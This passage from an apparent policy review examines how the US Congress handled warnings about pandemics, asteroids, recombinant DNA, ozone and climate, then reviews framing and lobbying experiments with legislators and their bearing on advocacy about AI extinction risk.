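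Even a small chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 could have justified spending $135 million, so that outcome alone does not make the decision wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg's more persuasive criticism is that officials decided too much too early. They could have paid for the vaccine in April and waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject it. Officials had considered a stockpile but feared that distributing it after an outbreak would take too long. They did not change the plan even after the Southern Hemisphere went through its winter without any sign of swine flu. The health department's reviewers recommended fixed dates for reconsidering any future programme. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that officials would also have faced blame if a pandemic had come and the vaccine had been late.

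### Pandemic money after 2005

Lister (2005) told Congress in *Pandemic Influenza* that the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected more than 120 people and killed more than 60 by November 2005. Health officials feared that it would begin to spread easily between people. The George W. Bush administration had already asked for $100 million for pandemic vaccine supply in each of the two previous years, and Congress had provided $50 million the first year and about $100 million the second.

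The requests became much larger in 2005. In February the administration asked for $120 million for the next fiscal year. On 1 November Bush asked for $7.1 billion to pay for detecting outbreaks, stockpiling vaccines and drugs, and local preparation (Bush, 2005, *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives Requesting Funds*). Between the two requests, the virus reached Europe and Hurricane Katrina struck.

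Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June, or about 85 per cent of the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) traces the money. Congress attached both sums to emergency bills that also paid for war and hurricane recovery. It declined to fund the later years of the plan in advance, and by November 2007 it had not provided the last instalment of about $1.2 billion. In 2007 Bush vetoed two bills that contained $625 million and $764 million for pandemic flu, because of disputes over the Iraq war and total spending.

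The health department's designated pandemic money therefore rose from $182 million in 2005 to $5.7 billion in 2006, then fell to $100 million in 2007. These figures exaggerate the drop, because the 2006 money was for purchases over several years and general health budgets also covered some preparation. But they show how much the funding depended on emergency bills.

Congress followed a similar pattern with COVID-19. It approved $8.3 billion in emergency money in early March 2020 and a relief package of about $2 trillion three weeks later. In 2022 the Biden administration asked for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics. Congress reorganised parts of the federal health system that December but did not provide that money, although by then COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but not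 preparation.

### A mandate to find asteroids, without the money

Of these dangers, an asteroid strike is the most clearly capable of causing extinction. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and the House science committee pressed NASA to search for objects that might hit Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across. It completed this search in 2010, according to a NASA release carried by SciTechDaily.

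Congress set a harder target in 2005, before NASA had finished the first search. It told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could kill millions of people if it hit a populated area, though it would not end civilisation. NASA had found 24 per cent of the estimated total by September 2014 and about 45 per cent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that rate, roughly two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s. It would probably take longer, because the remaining objects are harder to find.

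The 2005 law set a target but did not supply the money to meet it. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, according to an earlier audit by the same office. The programme's budget for 2025 was $41 million, which is a cut after inflation. NASA also needed a space telescope, because telescopes on the ground miss dark objects and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. It began studying one in 2016 but repeatedly gave the project less than it needed, including only $90 million of the $174 million needed for 2023. These shortfalls helped push the estimated cost of the telescope, NEO Surveyor, from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its launch from 2026 to as late as June 2028. If it works as planned, NASA will reach the 2005 target around 2040, twenty years late.

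The usual obstacles do not explain this well. No industry opposed the search, and six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. The Inspector General's office put much of the blame on NASA's own priorities. Planetary defence competes for money with scientific exploration missions, which most of the agency's scientists prefer, and in May 2025 the office in charge of it had one full-time civil servant. Bloomberg Law's *Killer-Asteroid Search Hits Bump as Biden Team Urges NASA Delay* (2022) reported that the Biden administration wanted to postpone the telescope while Congress wanted to go ahead. Congress responded with a law requiring NASA to prioritise the telescope and to report every year until it met the target.

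NASA has been more successful at deciding in advance when to raise the alarm. Under a 2017 policy, it must notify the White House and Congress if an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. An asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and NASA sent the notices. A month later, new observations had reduced the estimated risk almost to zero. Astronomers can write such a rule because they can calculate the odds of an impact from an object's orbit, whereas nobody in 1976 could have calculated the odds of a flu pandemic that way.

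### Recombinant DNA and the law that Congress never passed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ, partly because the bacterium they most often used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. In 1974 a panel of scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risk, and most complied. About 150 experts met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its suspected danger.

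This pause worked without legislation, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The scientists asked for a halt to a few kinds of experiment, named a body to write the rules and planned a conference to reconsider the halt. Most of the researchers also depended on a single funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It issued safety guidelines in June 1976, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants.

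The guidelines did not bind companies or privately funded laboratories, and members of Congress introduced bills to close this gap. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, counted twelve bills, with proposals ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through their committees in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached the floor.

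The bills failed for several reasons. Legislators disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules, such as those Cambridge, Massachusetts, was considering for Harvard and MIT. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978 that Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to let cities go further, while the House bill contained a strong federal override. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills. Biologists had first raised the alarm at the Gordon Conference in 1973. At its 1977 meeting, 137 delegates signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* in the libertarian magazine Reason. New evidence helped the scientists' case, as specialists in infectious disease thought it very unlikely that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic.

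The executive branch filled most of the gap. Other federal agencies that funded research adopted the NIH guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily. When NIH revised the guidelines in late 1978, the health secretary asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend them to private laboratories. NIH then relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience. By July 1981 it had exempted work with the standard *E. coli* strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. No laboratory accidentally created an epidemic germ in the first three decades of this research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

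A law based on the fears of 1977 would have been harder to relax than the guidelines, which is some reason to think Congress was right not to legislate. Fredrickson admitted that even the guidelines took thirty months to revise, because NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. But he was defending his own agency, which both funded the research and policed it. The good outcome also doesn't show that the guidelines were necessary, since the experiments may have been harmless all along.

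### Ozone and climate before the same Senate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1977 Congress still allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger health by damaging the stratosphere. The agency banned most CFC spray cans the next year. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, so the discovery did not prompt the first American law, though it probably helped bring about the treaty that followed.

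Governments signed that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, and the Senate approved it unanimously on 14 March 1988. About three months later, during a summer of severe heat and drought, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident that the world was warming and that natural variation was not the cause. His testimony made front pages. The same senators had just approved the ozone treaty, so neither their general short-sightedness nor the number of veto points in Congress can explain why they responded differently to the two warnings.

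In 1992 the Senate approved a climate treaty that contained no binding limits on emissions. In 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The House narrowly passed a cap on emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress passed the first law of comparable ambition in 2022, approving roughly $370 billion in subsidies and other spending on clean energy and climate. Congress repealed much of it in 2025.

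The best-known explanation for the contrast is cost. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argued that the United States followed its own perceived interests in both cases. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and government economists projected that continued ozone loss would cause more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no free-rider problem. Complying with Kyoto would have cost $50–100 billion a year, according to Bazerman (2006) in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, and much of the benefit would have gone to other countries.

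The cost explanation fits the broad contrast better than the sequence of events. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Grundmann (2012) disputed Sunstein's use of the ozone treaty as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis. The dates partly support that objection. The Senate had already voted 80–2 for aggressive action in 1987 when the government economists' study settled the argument inside the Reagan administration. The study therefore helps explain the president's position, but senators had relied on rougher estimates. In a 2008 reprint of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison also understates important differences between the two problems.

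American producers fought controls on CFCs until 1986, by which time progress on substitutes had made controls less costly. DuPont then supported an international freeze. It may have hoped to sell the substitutes, and it wanted a broad treaty so that production would not move to countries that stayed out. No comparable substitute for fossil fuels existed in 1988.

Skin cancer is easy to picture, and Sunstein thought this helped to mobilise Americans. Europeans faced the same danger, but their governments resisted controls on CFCs for years. When American negotiators stressed in 1985 that ozone levels might suddenly collapse, European officials accused them of "scare-mongering". The British government, which listened closely to the country's main CFC producer, led the opposition. The catastrophic framing did not overcome a strong economic interest, though one episode between diplomats is limited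 evidence about legislators.

### What scholars of warnings have concluded

Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, and his colleague Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had the information to anticipate it. Their examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. They argue that most such failures have cognitive, organisational and political causes at once, so fixing only one kind will not prevent the next failure. The cognitive causes include excessive optimism, self-serving views about who should pay, and reluctance to spend money on a danger that nobody has experienced. They advise leaders to work on three tasks, which West summarised in *Best In Brief* as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation.

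Those tasks help show where each response failed. Congress recognised the asteroid danger and passed a law, but NASA gave the search a low priority. With climate change, many legislators recognised the danger, but the government could not mobilise enough support for an expensive response.

The theory is less useful for deciding which warnings to believe. If swine flu had spread across the country in 1976 and Ford had done nothing, his inaction would have fitted the definition, since his advisers knew about both Fort Dix and 1918. Because the flu didn't spread, many of those involved remember his decision to act as a fiasco, though the information available in March 1976 was the same in either case. Bazerman's argument is strongest for climate change, where scientists were confident that serious harm would come and were uncertain mainly about its timing and form.

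Bazerman also discusses omission bias, the tendency to regard harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. In an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people refused a vaccine that would kill some children even though it would save more. The officials who recommended vaccinating the entire population in 1976 showed no such reluctance, perhaps because they did not yet have a figure for deaths from side effects. They stopped the vaccinations once they knew about the Guillain-Barré cases and still had no cases of swine flu to weigh against them.

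In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto argue that a warning about armed conflict is an attempt to persuade, and that its success depends partly on whether the recipient trusts the person giving it. They object to blaming every failure on leaders' lack of political will. Their account fits the events of 1976, when the government's own health officials delivered the warning and a panel of famous scientists endorsed it. Hansen also worked for the government and had strong evidence, but trust in the source was not enough when the remedy was expensive.

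### Testing the explanations

| Case | Recent incident | Cost of the remedy | Organised opposition | Agency able to act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | One death at Fort Dix | Low | Little at first | Yes (CDC) | Full funding in three weeks |
| Pandemic flu, 2005 | Bird flu abroad, Katrina | Moderate | Little | Yes (health department) | 85 per cent of the money in eight months |
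| Asteroids, 2005 | None | Low | None | Yes, but with other priorities (NASA) | Legal target, slow funding |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977–78 | None | Low | Scientists | Yes (NIH) | Guidelines but no law |
| Ozone, 1977–88 | Ozone hole, from 1985 | Low | Industry, until 1986 | Yes (EPA) | Law in 1977, treaty in 1988 |
| Climate, from 1988 | Heat and drought | High | Industry | Disputed powers until 2007 (EPA) | No comparable law until 2022 |

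A recent incident seems to affect the amount of money and the speed of action more than whether Congress acts at all. Congress passed the 1977 ozone law and the 2005 asteroid mandate without a recent incident, and the 1988 drought did not lead to a climate law. But the request for bird flu funding grew nearly sixtyfold over a nine-month period that included Hurricane Katrina.

Legislators do not always fund work to prevent a harm that is easy to imagine. Skin cancer was easy to imagine, which probably helped the ozone campaign, but an asteroid strike is at least as easy to imagine and the search for asteroids was still short of money. A cheap remedy seems closer to a requirement. In every case where Congress quickly did most of what advocates had asked, the remedy cost little compared with the federal budget or the economy. Low cost did not guarantee funding for the asteroid search, perhaps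 because no company or district stood to lose much if NASA missed its target.

Opposition from industry is hard to separate from cost, since companies fight hardest against the rules that would cost them most. DuPont changed its position when substitutes became practical, so the falling cost may partly explain its support. The role of a capable agency is easier to see. The CDC had a vaccination plan ready for Ford to approve, and NIH could regulate most recombinant DNA research without waiting for Congress. Such an agency can make a law less urgent, so counting statutes would wrongly record recombinant DNA as a case where the government did nothing.

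Advocates used alarming language in all six cases, but the results varied enormously, which is some evidence that alarming language alone does not decide the outcome. The cases don't rule out an effect from wording, because nobody tried a calmer version of the same appeal on a comparable Congress.

The cases also cannot establish which explanation matters most. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so with only six cases, several explanations fit equally well. The cases influenced one another, too. The health department studied the failures of 1976 when it wrote its later pandemic plans, and diplomats had the Montreal Protocol in mind when they negotiated over climate.

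Hindsight affects the choice of cases too. People remember a warning if it came true, a legislature made a famous mistake over it, or somebody wrote a book about it. They forget the many warnings that legislators ignored without consequence, so a list like this cannot show how often ignoring a warning is a mistake. The verdict on a case can also change over time. An observer in 2021 would have said that Congress had never passed a major climate law, an observer in 2023 that it had taken 34 years to pass one, and an observer in 2026 that it had passed one and then repealed much of it.

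## Decision experiments with serving politicians

Survey experiments can test whether politicians choose differently when the same problem is described in different words, a question that history leaves open. The decisions are hypothetical, though, so it is unclear whether the same politicians would vote that way when they also had to consider a party leader and lobbyists. Experiments with real outreach are a better guide to how they would act in office.

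### The disease problem

Most of this research builds on a question that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, put to university students. The United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and there are two ways to fight it. One group of 152 students read about lives saved:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

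Another group of 155 read about deaths:

- Under Programme C, 400 people die.
- Under Programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

This is an equivalence frame because A is the same programme as C, and B is the same gamble as D. The gamble saves 200 people on average (⅓ × 600), as many as the certain option, so people can reasonably prefer either. But 72 per cent of the students who read about lives saved chose the certain option, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw similar reversals among university faculty and physicians.

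They explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky options. People see outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost affects them less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. If deaths count in the same way, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of √400, or 20, while the gamble feels like a loss of ⅔ × √600, or about 16.3. Now the gamble looks better. The wording has moved the reference point from everybody dying to nobody dying. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

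The psychologist David Mandel disputes that readers take the two versions to mean the same thing. A sentence about saving 200 people doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. For them, the certain option really is better in the version about lives saved.

### Members of parliament compared with citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem and three other tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians answered on tablets and laptops during hour-long in-person interviews, according to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). In 2014, 154 of them answered the disease problem, and in 2015 up to 382 did the other tasks. The researchers also gave the disease problem to 1,557 citizens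 online, and the two voting tasks to about 4,400. The results below come from the study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, after reading about lives saved | 41 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Gamble, after reading about deaths | 80 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84 per cent | 71 per cent |
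| Keep the economic plan described as existing policy | 67 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Average sum needed to accept a delay, instead of $10 million sooner | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The change of wording moved politicians by 39 percentage points and citizens by 35, so political experience did not appear to reduce the effect. The effect on politicians was large in Belgium and Canada but only 16 points in Israel, and with 29 Israeli politicians in the sample, even that could be due to chance.

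The politicians who agreed to take part were not always representative. Conservatives held 54 per cent of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only about a third of the Canadian participants in 2014 and 22 per cent in 2015. This matters little for comparing the wordings, which were randomly assigned, but more for comparing politicians with citizens, because the two groups also answered in different settings.

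Wording has weaker effects when the stakes are economic. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) gave students and professionals, but no politicians, three economic policy problems modelled on the disease problem. Most respondents preferred the certain option when the outcomes were worded positively. When the outcomes were worded negatively, respondents showed no clear preference in two of the problems, and a small majority gambled in the third. Highly qualified respondents were about as susceptible to the wording as everyone else. Kuehnhanss and colleagues also cite a study by Bütler and Maréchal that found framing effects in a real Swiss referendum.

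### Failing programmes, existing policies and delayed benefits

In the loan task, a government had invested $500 million in small businesses five years earlier and expected to get it all back. It had recovered $450 million in one version and $300 million in another. Officials now wanted another $100 million to help struggling borrowers, and predicted that this would recover the missing money as well as the new $100 million. Politicians were more willing to continue, which Sheffer and colleagues attributed to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to spend more on something because one has already spent a lot on it.

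That interpretation is doubtful. If the officials were right, spending $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million, which is a good investment whatever happened before. Politicians may have trusted the officials more than citizens did. Every version included a loss, so the researchers could not check how many politicians would have extended a programme that had lost nothing. If past losses drove the decision, a larger loss should have increased support, but 81 per cent of politicians voted to continue after the larger loss and 86 per cent after the smaller one, a difference that could be due to chance.

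The evidence on existing policies is stronger. Politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent budget deficit, and the other with 5 per cent growth and a 5 per cent deficit. The researchers randomly chose which plan to present as the status quo. Sixty-nine per cent of politicians chose the 3 per cent plan when it was the status quo, but only 34 per cent did when it was the alternative. Among citizens the figures were 68 and 40 per cent. Sheffer and colleagues concluded that politicians favour existing policy more than citizens do, but the overall difference is small and comes mostly from Canada.

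In the last task, politicians chose between $10 million for a community centre within six months and a larger guaranteed sum after two years. On average, they agreed to wait once the later sum reached $14.3 million. Requiring 43 per cent more for an 18-month delay implies a discount rate of about 27 per cent a year, far above the rates governments normally use to evaluate projects. At that rate, a $100 benefit ten years away would be worth about $9 today, though people usually discount long delays less steeply than short ones. Jacobs and Matthews attributed much of voters' apparent impatience to distrust of government promises, but the later sum in this task was guaranteed.

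Politicians who read that an election would take place during the wait asked for $14.65 million on average, compared with $14 million for the rest, a difference that could again be due to chance. Politicians in less secure seats did not react more strongly than those in safe ones. The researchers also excluded 89 of the 300 politicians, and about half of the citizens, because their answers were inconsistent. The task shows that many politicians want a large payment for waiting, but it does not show that elections are the reason.

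### When voters are watching

In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) tested whether politicians think more carefully about a decision when they expect to answer for it. They gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States, whose choices also changed with the wording about gains and losses. They reminded some of the politicians that the decision was public and could affect their chances at the next election. Those who were reminded chose the risky option more often, but only if they meant to run again.

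The reminder may have encouraged risk because a politician who takes the certain option will have known deaths to explain, while one who gambles may have none. But the researchers could not randomly assign the intention to run again, and politicians who want another term may differ from the rest in other ways. The study in Belgium, Canada and Israel also tested accountability and found no clear effect on choices in the disease problem. About 60 per cent of politicians gambled when accountability was low and 54 per cent when it was higher. These results give little reason to expect that public scrutiny makes politicians more cautious about a catastrophe.

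### Evidence that conflicts with a politician's views

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark in 2014, and 954 took part. Danish councillors decide whether public bodies or private firms should provide many local services, and they disagree strongly about it. The researchers asked for their views on this, then showed them invented figures for two schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first school had more satisfied parents, but the second had a
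 higher proportion of them, 84 per cent against 77 per cent.

Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled public and private. The researchers chose at random whether the public or the private school was better. A parallel test used road maintenance instead of schools. With neutral labels, about three-quarters of councillors found the right answer, whatever their politics. With public and private labels, between 84 and 98 per cent answered correctly when the figures fitted their views best, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when the figures conflicted most with their views. Ordinary Danes made similar mistakes about schools.

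Baekgaard and colleagues ran another test with one, three or five rows of figures about medical rehabilitation, all favouring the same provider. They expected more evidence to help, but it did not. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mostly because councillors who liked the answer became better at finding it while the others hardly changed. The pattern was weaker when the public provider was better, so it is safer to conclude that extra evidence failed to persuade the sceptics than that it hardened their views.

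Some of this could have innocent explanations. A councillor who knows many good public schools might reasonably doubt one table that favours a private school, though the researchers thought this less likely because they had asked councillors to judge only from the figures. Councillors may also have answered carelessly, since they had nothing to lose by doing so. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, are more hopeful about the long run. They argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying clear evidence for years, so the evidence should eventually change their attitudes. Christensen and Moynihan point out that politicians who read the evidence correctly can still resist it by deciding that it isn't important.

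### Large benefits and uncertain results

A legislator also has to judge how much a programme is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied this with 191 unelected US federal government employees, most of them senior. Only 13 per cent of those invited took part. Each participant read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement.

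The officials would pay only about 2.1 times as much for a programme with ten times the impact, whereas someone who valued programmes strictly by their impact would pay ten times as much. The officials' elasticity was 0.33 (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). They responded even less to the number of people reached, with an elasticity of 0.24, so they valued a programme that helped ten times as many people about 1.7 times as much. A sample of the American public was less responsive than the officials, with an overall elasticity of 0.21.

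Some of this may reflect real preferences, because an official can value a programme for reasons unrelated to its size. But the officials became more responsive when the researchers made the comparison easier. The elasticity rose by 0.26 when officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, and by 0.20 when they had a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The calculator used only information the officials already had, so they seem to have had trouble with the arithmetic. Seeing the versions side by side may also have led officials to think the difference between them was supposed to matter.

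The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that when policymakers revised their beliefs after seeing the results of programme evaluations, they responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Someone who neglects precision would treat a rough estimate from a small trial almost like a firm one from a large trial. Toma and Bell cite work by Vivalt and others which found that policymakers care more about whether a study's setting resembles their own than about whether its method can establish cause and effect.

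### From 600 lives to human extinction

The politicians who answered the disease problem knew the size of the danger, the exact odds and what the certain option would achieve. Legislators who hear that AI could cause extinction know none of these things, and the experts who advise them disagree. These legislators also face a different choice, between strict rules on AI, which would bring a fairly certain loss, and doing nothing, which may bring no loss or may kill everybody.

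Prospect theory makes conflicting predictions about whether people will pay for protection against an unlikely catastrophe. People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss, which favours doing nothing, but they also give small probabilities too much weight, which favours paying. None of these experiments tested which tendency is stronger among politicians.

When the disease problem was described in terms of deaths, four politicians in five preferred a gamble in which everyone at risk would probably die, so hearing about deaths does not necessarily make legislators more cautious. A legislator thinking that way about AI might support an ambitious treaty with little chance of success, or faster development in the hope that better AI will solve the problem.

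Tversky and Kahneman also discuss how people value protection, which is closer to the decision about AI. In experiments, more people accepted a certain loss when researchers called it an insurance premium. In another study, people preferred a vaccine that gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains to one that worked in half of all cases, although both halved the risk. Advocates could similarly describe safety funding as insurance. They could also present a rule as a complete defence against one danger, such as AI that helps terrorists make a bioweapon, but this would be inaccurate because no AI rule fully protects against even a single danger. Tversky and Kahneman warned that such descriptions create an illusory sense of security. The people in these studies were not politicians.

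The preference for existing policy could help either side of the debate over banning superintelligence. Companies can describe unrestricted development as the status quo and a ban as a change. Supporters of a ban can say that they want to keep today's AI and that the companies want to replace it with something untested. Both descriptions are fairly accurate, so legislators may adopt the one they hear first or trust more.

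Citing a larger number of possible deaths would probably have only a limited effect. If Toma and Bell's result for the number of people reached held at this scale, officials would pay only about five times as much to prevent 8 billion deaths as to prevent 8 million. But this extrapolates far beyond the ordinary government programmes they studied, and some legislators may see extinction as different in kind from a very large disaster. The result about comparisons may be more useful. An advocate could present an AI safety budget alongside a pandemic budget and show what each is expected to prevent, though the figure for AI would be a guess.

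Unlike the Danish councillors' tables, the evidence on extinction has no single correct reading, so legislators who dislike the implications of a warning will also find it easier to dismiss. More reports may mainly reassure those who already agree. This problem should be smaller where legislators have not yet formed strong views on AI, so advocates have a reason to reach them before the issue divides the parties.

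Researchers could test several of these guesses. In *What policymakers want* (2026), participants say which of two programmes they would recommend, while the researchers separately vary the cost, the size of the study and the kind of evidence behind each programme. A version about AI could vary the number of deaths, the probability, the level of agreement among experts and how far a proposed rule would reduce the danger. It would need several hundred legislators to detect anything but large effects, so researchers would probably have to recruit from state or local government.

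## Field experiments on lobbying and outreach to legislators

Field experiments avoid the problem of hypothetical decisions because they study real contacts with legislators that an organisation usually planned to make anyway. Most of these trials took place in American state legislatures and concerned popular causes with little press coverage, such as veterans' benefits, but one of the largest was about AI.

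### An email about AI to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories or facts were better at getting legislators to pay attention to AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar. Each email also contained one of three things:

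- a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition;
- expert information, with a fact sheet;
- a description of the think tank and a link to its website, for comparison.

Each kind came in two versions, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other ethical and social effects. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

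Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the comparison email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two worked equally well, though they had expected expert information to work better on such a technical subject.

These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices that engaged depends on how many responded to the comparison email. Suppose each kind of email went to 2,430 offices and 5 per cent of the comparison group engaged, which is an invented figure. About 122 offices would have engaged with the comparison email, 156 with expert information and 163 with stories. Stories would have added 41 offices, only seven more than expert information did. If the comparison rate were 1 per cent, stories would have added about eight.

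Engagement here means attention, which is only the first step toward legislators using the information. Nobody asked the legislators to support a bill, and an aide can click on a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity without the legislator ever hearing of it. The comparison email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase may have occurred because people would rather open a story or a fact sheet than an organisation's home page.

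The competition and ethics versions did equally well, and this was true of both parties, according to Schiff and Schiff's summary for the London School of Economics. But the trial could have missed a modest difference. With the invented 5 per cent rate and about 3,650 offices receiving each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1 percentage point, a fifth of the base rate. The result also does not settle the argument about extinction and present harm, because the ethics version was about harms such as wrongful arrest and neither version mentioned extinction.

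Offices engaged more in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The researchers could not randomly assign either condition, so other differences between states may explain the pattern. If inexperience does make legislators more curious, the same emails would probably get less engagement now, because legislators in 2026 have heard far more about AI than those in 2021 had. States were already considering over 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026).

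### Briefings from a legislative staffer

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether information leads legislators to take a public position. He worked with a staffer for the veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature that had short sessions and few staff. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer chose four bills at random from a list of 16, and the staffer offered a briefing on them. A one-page report explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. The caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and the staffer told legislators so. Every legislator accepted a meeting.

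Zelizer then recorded which legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly added their names to it. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills on which the staffer had briefed them (41 of 304) and 8.1 per cent of those on which he had not (74 of 912), a difference of about one signature for every 19 bills he explained. After adjustment for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

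The briefings seem to have done more than tell legislators that a bill existed, because they had about the same effect on bills that reached a floor vote, which legislators would have heard of anyway, as on bills that did not. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators briefed on that bill were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than the rest, 93 per cent of whom voted yes, even though the sponsor had fixed the error by then. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators were paying attention to the content.

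The legislature was unusually short of information about veterans. It had abolished its veterans' committee, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. In Washington, a briefing on AI would compete with many others. Zelizer doubted that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as Obamacare.

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* found that legislators held inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost, and that expert research made these beliefs more accurate. This is more encouraging than the Danish experiment in which extra evidence failed to persuade sceptical councillors. But an AI briefing has no equivalent of an official cost estimate to cite for the probability of extinction.

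A briefing can affect legislators who never received it. Most members of the southern legislature shared office suites, and in a follow-up Zelizer found that the effects of briefings spread between legislators who were in regular contact. If so, comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators understates the effect, because some of the unbriefed heard the information second-hand. Proximity alone may not be enough, since earlier research on Congress found little influence between members with neighbouring offices, while the legislators Zelizer studied had largely chosen their suitemates.

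### The same information from lobbyists

The staffer had no stake in the bills. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether information also works when it comes from someone who does. In 2016 the researchers returned to the southern legislature with 16 new veterans' bills, the same staffer and an advocate for veterans' causes. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and had good relationships there. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to the staffer, the advocate or neither. Both gave the same information in person, and the advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators.

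The other three trials took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature. A private college's lobbyist and the president of a college trade association sent legislators information about higher education funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter.

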